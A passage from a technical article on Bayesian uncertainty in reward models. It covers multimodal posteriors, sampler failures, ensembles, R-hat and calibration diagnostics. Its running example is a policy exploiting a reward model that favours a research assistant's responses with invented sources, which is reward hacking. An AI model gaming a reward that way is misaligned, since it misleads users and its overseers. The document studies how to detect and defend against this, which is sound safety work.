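The first is that the merged networks lost abilities that the originals had. For the billion-parameter Pythia models, the barrier after matching was only 0.23, but accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 83.9% for an original model to 64.4% for the merged one. Li and Shen note that they optimized the matching on limited text and without such tasks, and more training might narrow the difference. Still, a low barrier on one kind of data did not guarantee good results on another.

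Loss on the training data also can't measure disagreement about outputs the data don't contain. Bürgin and colleagues describe changes to a network that hardly affect its output on the inputs it receives but can alter it substantially on others. They point out that a neuron with no access to one pixel of an image may recover its brightness from correlated pixels. It would then behave like a neuron that reads the pixel directly, except on images where the correlation fails. Similarly, the two reward functions in the research assistant example differ only on invented sources, so the barrier between them could be zero.

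Finally, a barrier that looks low to someone merging models can be very high for a sampler. Because the loss is an average over the data, a barrier of height b lowers the likelihood of n comparisons by a factor of about

e^(n·b)

For 10,000 comparisons and a barrier of 0.01, this is e¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴³. A chain could not cross the barrier there, although it might get around it by a curved route.

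The same arithmetic applies to the modes. If one solution's average loss on these 10,000 comparisons is 0.01 lower than another's, its likelihood is about 10⁴³ times higher. The solution with the higher loss then has almost no weight in the exact posterior, unless its basin is far wider or the prior strongly favors it. Similar test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two modes have comparable weights. The share of ordinary training runs that end in a mode doesn't reliably measure its weight either, because, as Yallup and colleagues stress, an optimizer need not reach modes in proportion to their probability. For example, 12 of the 100 BERT classifiers landed in the smaller cluster, but this doesn't mean the cluster has 12% of the posterior.

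### How much one chain or one basin can cover

Some of the strongest evidence against worrying about missed modes comes from Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of practical size, using 512 specialized processors. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They ran three chains and calculated R-hat for every predicted probability on the test set.

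R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predictions on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a collection of film reviews, but it was very large for some of the weights. The chains made similar predictions from different parts of parameter space, as one would expect if they were sampling different weight settings that compute the same functions.

A single chain also made widely varying predictions, and for some photographs it moved back and forth between giving the correct category a probability near 1 and a probability near 0. For the same total computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior has connected regions containing very different functions, and that a chain can travel through these regions. If reward posteriors are similar, one sufficiently long chain might find both explanations of the research assistant's comparisons.

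Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, re-examined the published chains and reached a less favorable conclusion. All three chains predicted the same category for 90% of the ordinary test photographs, but for fewer than 60% in some sets of artificially corrupted photographs. To check whether the limited number of draws explained this, Sharma and colleagues simulated chains by resampling the draws of the first one. These agreed on more than 94% of the photographs in every set. The real chains thus differed far more than the spread within one chain would suggest, and each had apparently missed part of the posterior.

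The two findings are compatible because the chains mostly agree where the training data constrain the predictions, and agree much less on unfamiliar inputs. The threshold of 1.1 is also looser than the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. But the re-examination doesn't prove that separate basins caused the disagreement. Resampling treats the draws as independent, so a chain moving slowly through one large connected region would produce the same pattern. The cause makes little difference to someone optimizing a policy, because a single chain understated the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs even after a run that would take too much compute for a large reward model.

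Better sampling wouldn't necessarily improve the predictions themselves there. Izmailov and colleagues found that the average over their chains was less accurate on heavily corrupted photographs than a single network trained the usual way.

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, took a different approach and asked how much of the benefit of a deep ensemble one basin can supply. They trained a network part of the way and then split the training into five runs that saw the data in different orders. If the split comes late enough, all five runs end in the same basin. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the results for a standard image network were:

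| | Average accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| Five networks from one basin | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| Five networks from one basin, imitating networks from other basins | 75.3% | 77.6% |

In the second row, one basin supplied about half of the improvement, though it supplied most of it on the easier CIFAR-10. For the third row, Lion and colleagues started again from the partly trained network but also rewarded each member for imitating a network from another basin. The resulting ensemble stayed in a single basin and performed almost as well as the separately trained one, although a larger gap remained for transformers. They conclude that one basin contains much of the knowledge found in others, but that this knowledge is hard to find without already having the other networks.

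However, accuracy overstates how well the imitating networks capture uncertainty. Their ensemble did well partly because each member was individually better. Combining the members added 2.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the separately trained networks, which suggests that the imitating networks disagreed less usefully. Lion and colleagues also measured disagreement directly and found that it fell as the members became better connected. A reward posterior confined to one basin could therefore predict human preferences almost as well as a broader one and still understate uncertainty.

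### Comparing rankings on the policy's outputs

A missed mode matters if it changes the ranking of outputs that the policy can produce, so it is more useful to compare the rewards directly than to count modes or measure the barriers between them. Those measurements don't settle the question, because two modes may assign identical rewards despite a high barrier between them, and two solutions may disagree about an exploit even if they are connected.

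To apply this test, developers need a second solution to compare with the one they sampled, such as a reward model from another training run that fits the comparisons about equally well. They draw many answers from the policy for each prompt and score them with both reward models. They should rank each answer only against other answers to the same prompt, since the overall level of the rewards is arbitrary.

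The top of the ranking deserves the most attention. Suppose that a prompt has 100 candidate answers, and the two models rank 99 of them in the same order. The sampled model ranks the remaining answer first, and the other model ranks it last. The two rankings then differ on 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2%, and Kendall's rank correlation, which equals 1 for identical rankings, is 0.96. But if best-of-n sampling used the sampled model to choose among the 100 answers, it would return the one that the other model ranks last.

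A change in ranking can also be trivial, if the answers involved are nearly tied. It therefore helps to measure what the policy would lose if the second model were correct. Let y₁ be the answer that the sampled model ranks first, y₂ the answer that the second model ranks first, and r₂ the reward according to the second model. The loss is

r₂(y₂) − r₂(y₁)

This loss is zero if both models rank the same answer first, and close to zero if the second model gives the two models' top answers nearly the same reward. In the research assistant example, the sampled mode ranks the response with forty invented sources first, and the loss is 1 − (−5) = 6. Developers should compare this loss with the differences among draws from the sampled mode. If some of those draws also rank y₁ low, the reported uncertainty reflects at least part of the disagreement between the modes. If they all rank it first, as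 in the example, the uncertainty penalty does not account for that disagreement.

The test can miss rare disagreements. If a fraction p of the policy's outputs lies in the disagreement region, developers need about 3/p independent outputs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one from that region, or about 3,000 outputs if p is one in a thousand. A test that finds no disagreement also applies only to the second solution tested and the current policy. Training against the sampled mode makes outputs whose reward it overestimates more common, so developers should repeat the comparison with outputs from the optimized policy.

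## Sampling from more than one mode

A posterior estimate can include a second mode only if the method used to produce it reaches that mode. Of the usual methods, the Laplace approximation and variational inference describe only the area around one solution. Markov chains can in principle move from one mode to another, but they rarely do in practice. Separate training runs can find other modes because they start from different points.

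### Describing the surroundings of one solution

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network with parameters θ*, measures how sharply the log posterior falls off in each direction, and replaces the posterior with a Gaussian of the same curvature:

q(θ) = N( θ*, H⁻¹ )

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at θ*. The formula uses only the posterior's shape at θ*, so a second mode cannot affect the result, no matter how much probability it holds.

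The main difficulty is the size of H, which has d² entries for d parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with seven billion. Developers therefore approximate H or restrict the method to part of the network, often the last layer. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the method to a reward model fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The Gaussian covers only those matrices.

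Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions, usually Gaussians, and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior. The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = average over q of [ log q(θ) − log p(θ | D) ]

The divergence is an average over q, so it becomes very large if q covers a region where the posterior is close to zero, but increases much less if q leaves out a region where the posterior is high.

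Suppose the reward of the unusual response is the only parameter in the research assistant example. The posterior then has 80% of its probability around 3 (mode 1) and 20% around −5 (mode 2), each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A Gaussian that matches mode 1 has a divergence of log(1/0.8), or 0.22, and one that matches mode 2 has a divergence of 1.6. A Gaussian with the posterior's overall mean of 1.4 and standard deviation of 3.2 has a divergence of about 73, because most of its probability lies where the posterior is almost zero. The optimization therefore settles on one mode, usually one near its starting point.

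Variational inference with a separate mean and variance for each weight doubles the number of parameters but otherwise takes about as much compute as ordinary training. It can also infer a distribution over the reward directly, as *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) does from a few demonstrations.

### Letting a chain travel

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics turns ordinary training into a sampler by adding noise. Let U(θ) be the negative log posterior, up to a constant, so that low points fit well and ridges separate the basins. Thaler, Doehner and Zavadlav (2022), in *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials*, give the update rule:

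θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − (λₖ/2) · ∇Ũ(θₖ) + ηₖ, where ηₖ ~ N(0, λₖI)

Ũ is an estimate of U from a small random batch of the data, scaled up to the size of the full dataset, and λₖ is the step size. Without the noise ηₖ, this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

The gradient pulls the parameters towards the bottom of the basin while the noise pushes them around in it. The parameters can cross a ridge only if the noise pushes them uphill for many steps in a row, which becomes exponentially less likely as the ridge gets higher. The step size also shrinks during the run, because the method leaves out the accept-or-reject test and is only accurate for small steps. With the schedule that Thaler and colleagues used in their larger experiments, λₖ falls to about 1/160 of its initial value after 10,000 updates. By the time the chain produces usable samples, it is even less likely to leave its basin. Each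 update takes about as much compute as a training step, but sampling needs many more steps than training.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the parameters as the position of a ball on the surface U. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its path, and accepts or rejects the end point. The ball can travel a long way inside a basin, but it can't climb higher than its kinetic energy allows. In the earlier example, thirty comparisons become coin flips in the low-probability valley, so U rises there by 30 × log 2, or about 20.8. If the way across is a straight line, the push along that line must be almost 6.5 standard deviations from zero, which happens about once in ten billion pushes. The simple random-jump sampler had a one in a billion chance of stepping into the same valley. Yao and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mangoubi and others that even an optimally tuned Hamiltonian sampler can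 mix as poorly as random jumps when there are two modes. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every step of the simulated path requires a gradient over the full dataset.

Tempering lowers the ridges by raising the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature above 1. At T = 10, a drop in probability by a factor of 2³⁰ becomes a drop by a factor of 2³, or 8, which a chain crosses easily. In parallel tempering, chains run at several temperatures and occasionally swap their current settings, so the chain at T = 1 can move to a basin that a hotter chain found.

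A swap usually succeeds only if the two chains have similar values of U. For a Gaussian posterior with d parameters, U averages dT/2 above its minimum, with a standard deviation of T√(d/2). With a million parameters, the standard deviation is only 0.14% of the average. Raising T from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.14% takes about 1,600 chains. Yao and colleagues add that tempering is sensitive to tuning and doesn't help if a narrow passage connects the basins instead of a ridge separating them. They consider tempering unlikely to work for large statistical models.

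Practitioners often use a temperature below 1 because it improves predictions. Thaler and colleagues used T = 0.01 in one experiment, where T = 1 gave unstable simulations without a lot of data. Lowering the temperature makes crossings between modes far harder, and at T = 0.01 the factor of 2³⁰ becomes 2³⁰⁰⁰.

Another approach, cyclical step sizes, periodically makes the steps large again so that the chain can leave its basin, then shrinks them to collect samples in the next one. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared three such cycles with separate training runs on image classification. The cycles produced different functions, but those from separate runs were significantly more diverse. Unlike the cycles, separate runs can also take place in parallel.

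### Starting again from somewhere else

Starting again from random weights avoids the ridges. An untrained network fits the data badly, so it starts high on the surface U, where training can lead down into many basins. Developers can run a Markov chain from each start, or simply train a network from each one and keep the trained networks as a deep ensemble.

Fort and colleagues measured how much diversity random starts add. They trained image classifiers on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and applied them to photographs of house numbers. No answer is correct there, so the networks should be uncertain. For each method, the researchers took five networks and measured how far their predicted probabilities lay from the average of the five:

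| Source of the five networks | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints of one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian around one solution, correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian around one solution, independent weights | 0.034 |

The method in the last row resembles the simplest form of variational inference, and its networks disagreed less than a tenth as much as those from separate starts. Samples drawn around one solution often had quite different weights but still made similar predictions.

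The members of a deep ensemble are not draws from the posterior. Each member sits at a local peak, so even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) explains. This makes little difference in the research assistant example. If eight of ten members give the unusual response a reward of exactly 3 and two give it −5, the ensemble's variance is 10.24, compared with 10.28 for the full posterior.

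Sampling around each ensemble member can add the missing within-mode variance. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on images, text and molecules, with three local sampling methods and ensembles of up to 20 networks. Local sampling helped small ensembles. With ten or more members, plain ensembles usually predicted better on new data of the same kind as the training data, though local sampling was still slightly better at detecting unfamiliar data. Jordahn and colleagues recommend using the available memory for more members if possible, and sampling only the last layer if not.

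Repulsive ensembles add a training term that pushes the members apart. Some versions provably converge to the true posterior, but McAfee and Barnes report that they have not outperformed plain ensembles. Pushing weights apart can produce relabelled copies of the same function, so for a reward posterior it makes more sense to push apart the rewards that members assign to outputs like those the policy produces.

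### A measurement from molecular physics

Thaler and colleagues compared sampling from a single chain with sampling from several starts, on a problem where they knew the correct answer. The networks had to learn the Lennard-Jones potential, a formula for the energy of two atoms at a given distance. The energy is very high when the atoms are close together, dips into a well at a moderate distance, and approaches zero as they move apart. The training data were 100 points from a narrow stretch of the well. Outside that stretch, many curves fit the data.

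The network had one hidden layer of 64 neurons, small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The researchers ran ten Hamiltonian chains as a reference and compared them with a single Langevin chain, ten Langevin chains and an ensemble of ten networks. Each sampling method supplied 100 draws in total, so the single chain had as many as the ten chains together. The errors in the table are fractions of the well's depth, measured on new points from the training interval:

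| Method | Error inside the interval | Uncertainty outside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| One Langevin chain | 0.011 | far too narrow |
| Ten Hamiltonian chains | 0.014 | reference |
| Ten Langevin chains | 0.023 | close to the reference, too wide at medium distances |
| Ten ensemble members | 0.025 | close to the reference, too narrow at short distances |

The single chain had the lowest error where there were data but was highly overconfident elsewhere. Someone choosing between these methods by held-out error would have picked the worst one for judging unfamiliar inputs. The intervals from the methods with ten starts contained the true curve over a wide range of distances.

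A better sampler did not solve the problem, because a single Hamiltonian chain also stayed in one mode. The uncertainty estimates of all three methods tended to improve with more starts. A single Hamiltonian chain did give wide intervals when the researchers assumed that the data were much noisier than they were, but the error inside the interval then rose to 0.044, about three times that of the reference. The equivalent for a reward model would be to assume a β that is too low, which treats annotators as less reliable than they are.

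Using several starts also helped with larger networks that simulated liquid water. The researchers trained the networks on data at 298 K and tested them at 260 K. A single chain was again highly overconfident, but an ensemble of eight networks gave accurate intervals, as did combining the seven usable chains out of eight. Each chain took 10,000 passes through the data and each ensemble member only 100, yet the ensemble was slightly more accurate. At the training temperature, even the multi-chain intervals were too narrow, mostly because the average prediction was inaccurate.

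In a third test, on a small molecule called alanine dipeptide, every method's intervals were too narrow to account for the error, even with several starts. A network trained with a different objective matched the correct result, but under the posterior that the methods were sampling, it was less probable than a sampled network by a factor of e²⁵⁸⁷², so even a perfect sampler would have missed it. The same can happen with reward models if the likelihood is wrong. For example, if annotators consistently favor confident answers over correct ones, the reward function that developers want may have practically no posterior probability, in which case better sampling won't find it.

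### Alternatives that the features exclude

Freezing everything but the last layer leaves a posterior with a single mode, as mentioned earlier. To see why, write the reward as w · φ(x, y), where φ is the fixed list of features that the network computes and w holds the last-layer weights. For comparison i, let zᵢ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. With a Gaussian prior, the log posterior is

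log p(w | D) = Σᵢ log σ(w · zᵢ) − ‖w‖² / 2τ² + constant

Now move w along a straight line in any direction v of length 1. The second derivative along this line is

− Σᵢ σᵢ(1 − σᵢ)(v · zᵢ)² − 1/τ², where σᵢ = σ(w · zᵢ)

No term in the sum is negative, so the whole expression is always below zero. The log posterior therefore curves downward everywhere along every line, so it has at most one peak on each line. Two modes would create two peaks on the line through them, so the posterior can have at most one mode.

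Whether this posterior is wide enough depends on the features. Suppose one feature of the research assistant's answers is the number of invented sources. It is zero in every comparison, so the data don't constrain its weight, which keeps its prior standard deviation τ. If τ is 0.1, the response with forty invented sources has a reward uncertainty of at least 40 × 0.1 = 4. That is enough for a penalty to work, so a single mode represents the uncertainty well in this case.

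Now suppose that the features include only the total number of sources. Forty invented sources and forty genuine ones have the same features, so every w gives both responses the same reward. The frozen features exclude mode 2, so no sampler can recover it by exploring w. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward-model ensembles, raises a similar objection to methods that optimize against the worst reward in a computed uncertainty set. Such a set accounts for uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons, but not for uncertainty in the features learned during pretraining.

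### Reward models that share a checkpoint

Fine-tuning the whole network lets the features change, but separate runs may still end up in the same basin. Some of the evidence comes from *WARM*, in which Rame, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their parameters into a single model. All the runs started from the same pretrained language model but differed in training settings and data order. Averaging works only if the loss stays low on the straight line between the models, which is usually not true of separately pretrained networks.

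Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, review the research on combining models and call a shared pretrained start the most important condition for success. They explain it with a bound on how much worse the average of two trained models can be:

loss(θ_avg) − ½ [ loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂) ] ≤ (C/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

C is the maximum curvature of the loss. Fine-tuning typically moves the parameters only a short way, so two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint stay close together. Halving the distance between them reduces the bound to a quarter. Because the models share a starting point, corresponding neurons also have similar roles in both, so they don't need to be matched first.

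This makes models easier to merge but new modes harder to find. Song and Zheng cite a 2023 finding by Lubana and others that models joined by a straight low-loss path tend to rely on similar mechanisms. Fort and colleagues also found that random starting weights added more diversity than data order, and fine-tuning runs share nearly all their starting weights. Still, a shared checkpoint doesn't guarantee a shared basin, as the two clusters of BERT classifiers showed.

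The members of a fine-tuning-seed ensemble share one pretrained network, while each member of a pretraining-seed ensemble has its own, so the members' features differ even before fine-tuning. *Helping or Herding?* tested both kinds and notes that later work on more efficient ensembles, using low-rank adapters or weight averaging, covered only fine-tuning-seed ensembles. Repeating the pretraining is too expensive for most developers. A cheaper substitute is to fine-tune published language models from different families. Because their architectures differ, these models don't belong to one posterior over parameters, but they can still reveal rewards that a single checkpoint would miss.

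### How many starts are enough

Suppose that a fraction q of random starts leads to a particular basin. If the starts are independent, the chance that all K of them miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − q)ᴷ

For a basin that catches 20% of starts, this is 80% with one start, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Rarer basins need many more:

| Share of starts that reach the basin | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
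|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a basin, developers need 14 starts if 20% of starts reach it and 59 if 5% do. An ensemble of five, which is a common size, will often miss a basin that 20% of starts reach.

The formula assumes that each start independently has the same chance q of reaching the basin. Runs from one checkpoint may violate this assumption. If no run from that checkpoint can reach the basin, more runs won't help, even if half of all possible checkpoints would lead there.

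Accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop adding members. McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, and found that the gains in accuracy and uncertainty estimates levelled off at about 10 to 20 members. But if only 5% of starts lead to a basin, an ensemble of ten has a 60% chance of missing it, and finding it might not noticeably improve the average prediction on familiar data.

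### Weighting the modes

Once developers have found several modes, they have to weight them. The share of starts that reach a mode is an unreliable measure of its posterior weight.

The share of chains that end up in a mode can differ greatly from that mode's posterior probability. Yao and colleagues generated 30 numbers, about two-thirds of them near 5 and one-third near −5, and fitted a model with these proportions fixed and the two centres unknown. The correct mode puts the larger group at 5, and a second mode swaps the centres. With exactly 20 numbers near 5 and 10 near −5, the correct mode is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as probable. Four of their eight chains got stuck in the wrong mode, so weighting the chains equally would give it 50% of the probability instead of about 0.1%.

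The exact posterior weight is proportional to the evidence, which is the integral of likelihood times prior over the basin. The Laplace approximation estimates it as the height of the mode times the volume of its basin:

Zₖ ≈ p(D | θₖ) · p(θₖ) · (2π)^(d/2) · det(Hₖ)^(−1/2)

This estimate depends on volume, so in high dimensions it is very sensitive to the widths of the basins. If one basin is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 21,000 times as large. A small error in measuring the widths can therefore change which mode gets more weight.

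Egéa and colleagues place a Gaussian at every known mode and weight the Gaussians by this formula, which gives the multi-modal Laplace approximation. To correct the approximation's errors, they run a Markov chain that proposes settings drawn from the mixture and accepts or rejects them by comparing the true posterior with the approximation. The chain can jump from one basin to another without crossing the ridge between them. They prove that the approximation's error shrinks like 1/√n as the amount of data n grows. But their guarantee requires an amount of data that grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of parameters, and the method requires a list of all the modes, with the posterior curved in every direction at each one. For a large reward model, it is more realistic to apply such a method to a small part of the network.

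Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combined modes predict data left out of the fit. If pₖ is the prediction of mode k, the weights maximize

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ · pₖ( yᵢ | all data except yᵢ )

Yao and colleagues tested stacking on a network with 40 hidden neurons that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 2s. They trained it on 1,000 images with 50 Hamiltonian chains. When the chains started from widely scattered settings, many ended in poor solutions. These worsened the predictions of the equal-weight average but not those of the stacked average, which also predicted better than the best single chain. Evidence-based weighting put nearly all the weight on one chain, and not always the best one. When all the chains started close to zero, they gave practically the same predictions, so it made no difference how they were weighted.

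Stacking also lets developers combine fast approximations. On a leukemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,128 genes, each run of variational inference took less than a minute and was inaccurate by itself. Stacking about ten runs gave predictions close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which took hours.

However, stacking weights are not posterior weights, and they can be misleading for a reward posterior. If two modes predict all the comparisons equally well, every division of the weight between them gets the same score, so the data can't determine the weights. Yao and colleagues add a mild preference for equal weights to break such ties. Without this preference, stacking gives all the weight to one mode if it predicts every comparison even slightly better. Suppose its average advantage is 0.0001 in log probability over 10,000 comparisons. The likelihood ratio is then e, so with equal priors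 and volumes the posterior weights are 73% and 27%. Stacking would drop the second mode, although it may be the only one that penalizes invented sources.

Deep ensembles usually give every member the same weight, which is reasonable if the members come from the same training recipe and fit about equally well. When Jordahn and colleagues used stacking to weight the members of their image-classification ensembles, the weights were almost exactly uniform. But equal weighting gives each mode a weight equal to the share of starts that reached it, so a rare mode can have too little weight to matter. If one of 50 members is in mode 2, the unusual response has a mean reward of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 1.14. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 1.7, which is still above the familiar response's 0.9.

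Developers who want a cautious policy may do better to group ensemble members that give similar rewards to the policy's outputs, then weight the groups equally. With half the weight on each mode, the penalized reward of the unusual response is about −5, so the policy rejects it. These weights are not meant to estimate the posterior. They also give a badly trained network as much influence as a whole group of good ones, so developers first have to remove runs that clearly fit the comparisons worse.

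## Checking whether a sampler has missed a mode

No test can prove that a sampler has found every mode, because its output contains no sign of a mode it never reached. Several checks can still expose a missed mode, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least work. The easiest check uses only the draws from an existing chain, and the most demanding is a trial run of the whole training process with a reward function that the developers already know.

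### Traces and R-hat from one start

A trace plot shows the value of one quantity at every step of a chain, and can show that the chain is still drifting or hardly moving. For the Atari game Breakout, Brown and Niekum ran one chain of 100,000 steps over the 65 weights in the last layer of their reward network. They plotted three randomly chosen weights and wrote that the plots "appear to be rapidly mixing". This is good evidence that the three weights moved freely in the region the chain explored, but it can't rule out a mode in a region the chain never entered.

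The proof that a last-layer posterior has a single mode doesn't quite cover Brown and Niekum's case, because they rescaled the weights after every step so that the absolute values added up to 1. The proof relies on moving the weights along a straight line, and a line between two rescaled settings usually passes through settings whose absolute values add up to less than 1. Their posterior may well have had one mode, but three traces aren't enough to show it.

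In the research assistant example, a chain stuck in mode 1 would produce a trace that looks ideal, with the reward of the unusual response staying around 3 and rarely leaving the range from 2.6 to 3.4. R-hat computed from the two halves of this chain would be close to 1. The effective sample size, which estimates how many independent draws the chain is equivalent to, could be close to 1,000 for a chain of 1,000 draws, well above the minimum of 400 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. They also note that when several chains are in well-separated modes, the estimate is close to the number of modes found. Adding a second chain around −5 would therefore reduce it from about 1,000 to about 2.

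Vehtari and colleagues suggest replacing trace plots with rank plots. These require several chains. One pools the draws from all of them, ranks the draws from lowest to highest, and plots a histogram of each chain's ranks. If the chains agree, the histograms are roughly flat. With one chain in each mode, the chain around −5 has all the low ranks and the chain around 3 has all the high ones.

### R-hat on predicted rewards from several starts

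The next check is to start chains from widely scattered settings and compute R-hat for the rewards they predict. R-hat for the weights is less useful because chains in relabelled copies of one solution have different weights but predict the same rewards. With 1,000 draws per chain, the example gives:

| Position of the two chains | R-hat, familiar response | R-hat, unusual response |
|---|---|---|
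| One in each mode | about 1 | about 28 |
| Both in mode 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

R-hat is about 28 because the variance within each chain is 0.04, the variance of the two chain means, 3 and −5, is 32, and the square root of 1 + 32/0.04 is about 28. But if only 20% of starts lead to mode 2, two chains end up in the same basin 68% of the time, and R-hat is then close to 1 for every output.

Developers should compute R-hat on outputs from the optimized policy, as with the comparison of rankings. They can score these outputs with the saved draws, without rerunning the chains. They should also examine the largest R-hat values individually, because a policy could concentrate on outputs like the 2% of film-review predictions for which Izmailov and colleagues found a high R-hat.

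Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so two chains can agree about every preference and still have a high R-hat. Subtracting the reward of a fixed reference answer to the same prompt avoids this false alarm. With the familiar response as the reference, R-hat for the unusual response is about 25, so the real disagreement is still obvious.

The value also depends on the version of R-hat. The one Vehtari and colleagues recommend replaces the draws with their ranks, converted to a normal scale, which makes it reliable for distributions with extreme values. In the example, it gives about 1.8 instead of 28. This is still far above the threshold of 1.01, but the result would be the same if the second mode were at −50, because the ranks would not change. The gap between the chains' mean rewards is therefore worth reporting too.

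Chains can also have the same mean but different spreads. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains, one with a third of the variance of the others, and the older R-hat stayed below 1.1. Their version catches this by also comparing how far the draws lie from the median. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, check different parts of the distribution separately. They record whether each draw lies below a given threshold, compute R-hat from these yes-or-no values, and take the largest result over all thresholds. Low thresholds matter most for a cautious policy, because a missed mode does harm when it contains low rewards.

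Large reward models often make it practical to run only short chains, and ordinary R-hat is too strict for these. R-hat falls below 1.01 only when the variance between chain means is at most about 2% of the variance within chains, which takes roughly 50 independent draws per chain. Chains with ten independent draws each would typically give an R-hat of about 1.05 even if they were sampling correctly.

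Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, solve this problem by running many short chains in groups. All the chains in a group start at the same point but use different random numbers. The statistic compares the groups:

nested R-hat = √( 1 + variance between group means / variance within groups )

Averaging over the M chains in a group divides the random variation by M but doesn't reduce the influence of their shared starting point, so a high value indicates that the results still depend on where the chains started.

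Margossian and colleagues tested this with 2,048 chains in 16 groups of 128. One of their six problems had 100 parameters and two well-separated modes with unequal weights. Each chain stayed in one mode. After 1,000 warm-up steps, both the error and nested R-hat were still large, so nested R-hat correctly indicated the failure.

They caution that chains can agree and "still all be wrong". When a distribution has several modes, they say this happens more often because there are too few starting points than because the points are too close together. If each starting point has a 20% chance of leading to a particular mode, 2,048 chains started from two points will miss that mode 64% of the time, and the same number started from 16 points will miss it 3% of the time. They recommend 8 to 256 starting points for 2,048 chains. For a reward model, each separately trained network could be the starting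 point for one group of short chains.

### Calibration on held-out comparisons

*RewardUQ* uses two measures to test calibration on held-out comparisons. The expected calibration error (ECE) concerns the predicted probabilities. It sorts the comparisons into bins by the predicted chance that the first answer wins, and then compares predictions with results:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · | fₘ − pₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of comparisons in bin m, n is the total number of comparisons, pₘ is the average prediction in the bin, and fₘ is the share of the bin's comparisons that the first answer won. If the average prediction in a bin is 80% but the first answer won 70% of the time, the bin adds 0.1 times its share of all comparisons.

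The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) concerns the reported uncertainty. Let r be the predicted reward, u its uncertainty, and k the number of standard deviations on each side of the interval. The lowest plausible chance that y beats y′ combines the bottom of one interval with the top of the other:

p_low = σ( [ r(y) − k·u(y) ] − [ r(y′) + k·u(y′) ] )

EBCE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · max( average p_low in bin m − fₘ, 0 )

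This error counts only lower bounds that turn out to be too high. Each pair enters in both orders, so counting upper bounds that are too low would give the same result. Very wide intervals therefore get a perfect score even though they are useless, so the error needs to be read alongside the width of the intervals.

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: ensembles of small networks on top of a frozen language model, ensembles of LoRA adapters, random dropout of units at prediction time, and a Bayesian last layer. The language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On RewardBench, a widely used set of comparisons, ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04. No method was best throughout, and the language model's size and initial training made the most difference. The methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. When the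 ensemble of small networks started from a general-purpose model instead, its EBCE rose sharply at 32 billion parameters.

The study deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how the intervals behave on an optimized policy's outputs. A stuck sampler could also do well on the same measures. In the earlier test with 1,000 pairs, where mode 2 was correct, its errors on the unusual response added less than 0.02 to ECE. With k = 2, the sampler's lower bound on that response's chance of beating the familiar one is σ(2.6 − 1.2), or 80%, which adds about 0.008 to EBCE. When *RewardUQ* selected training settings, it accepted an ECE of up to 0.05 and an EBCE of up to 0.01, so a stuck sampler with no other errors would meet both limits.

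*RewardUQ* also reports the share of predictions that are confident but wrong, counting a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. This share would be more informative if measured on the optimized policy's outputs. The stuck sampler's predictions are confident for every pair of a familiar and an unusual response, and if mode 2 is correct, nearly all of them are wrong. With the full posterior, the intervals overlap, so none of these predictions counts as confident.

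Choosing a method by its score on held-out data can even favor a posterior that is too narrow. In one regression test in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019), the prior assumed more variation than the data contained. All but one of the approximate methods gave narrower predictions than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, but fit the held-out data about as well as it did or better.

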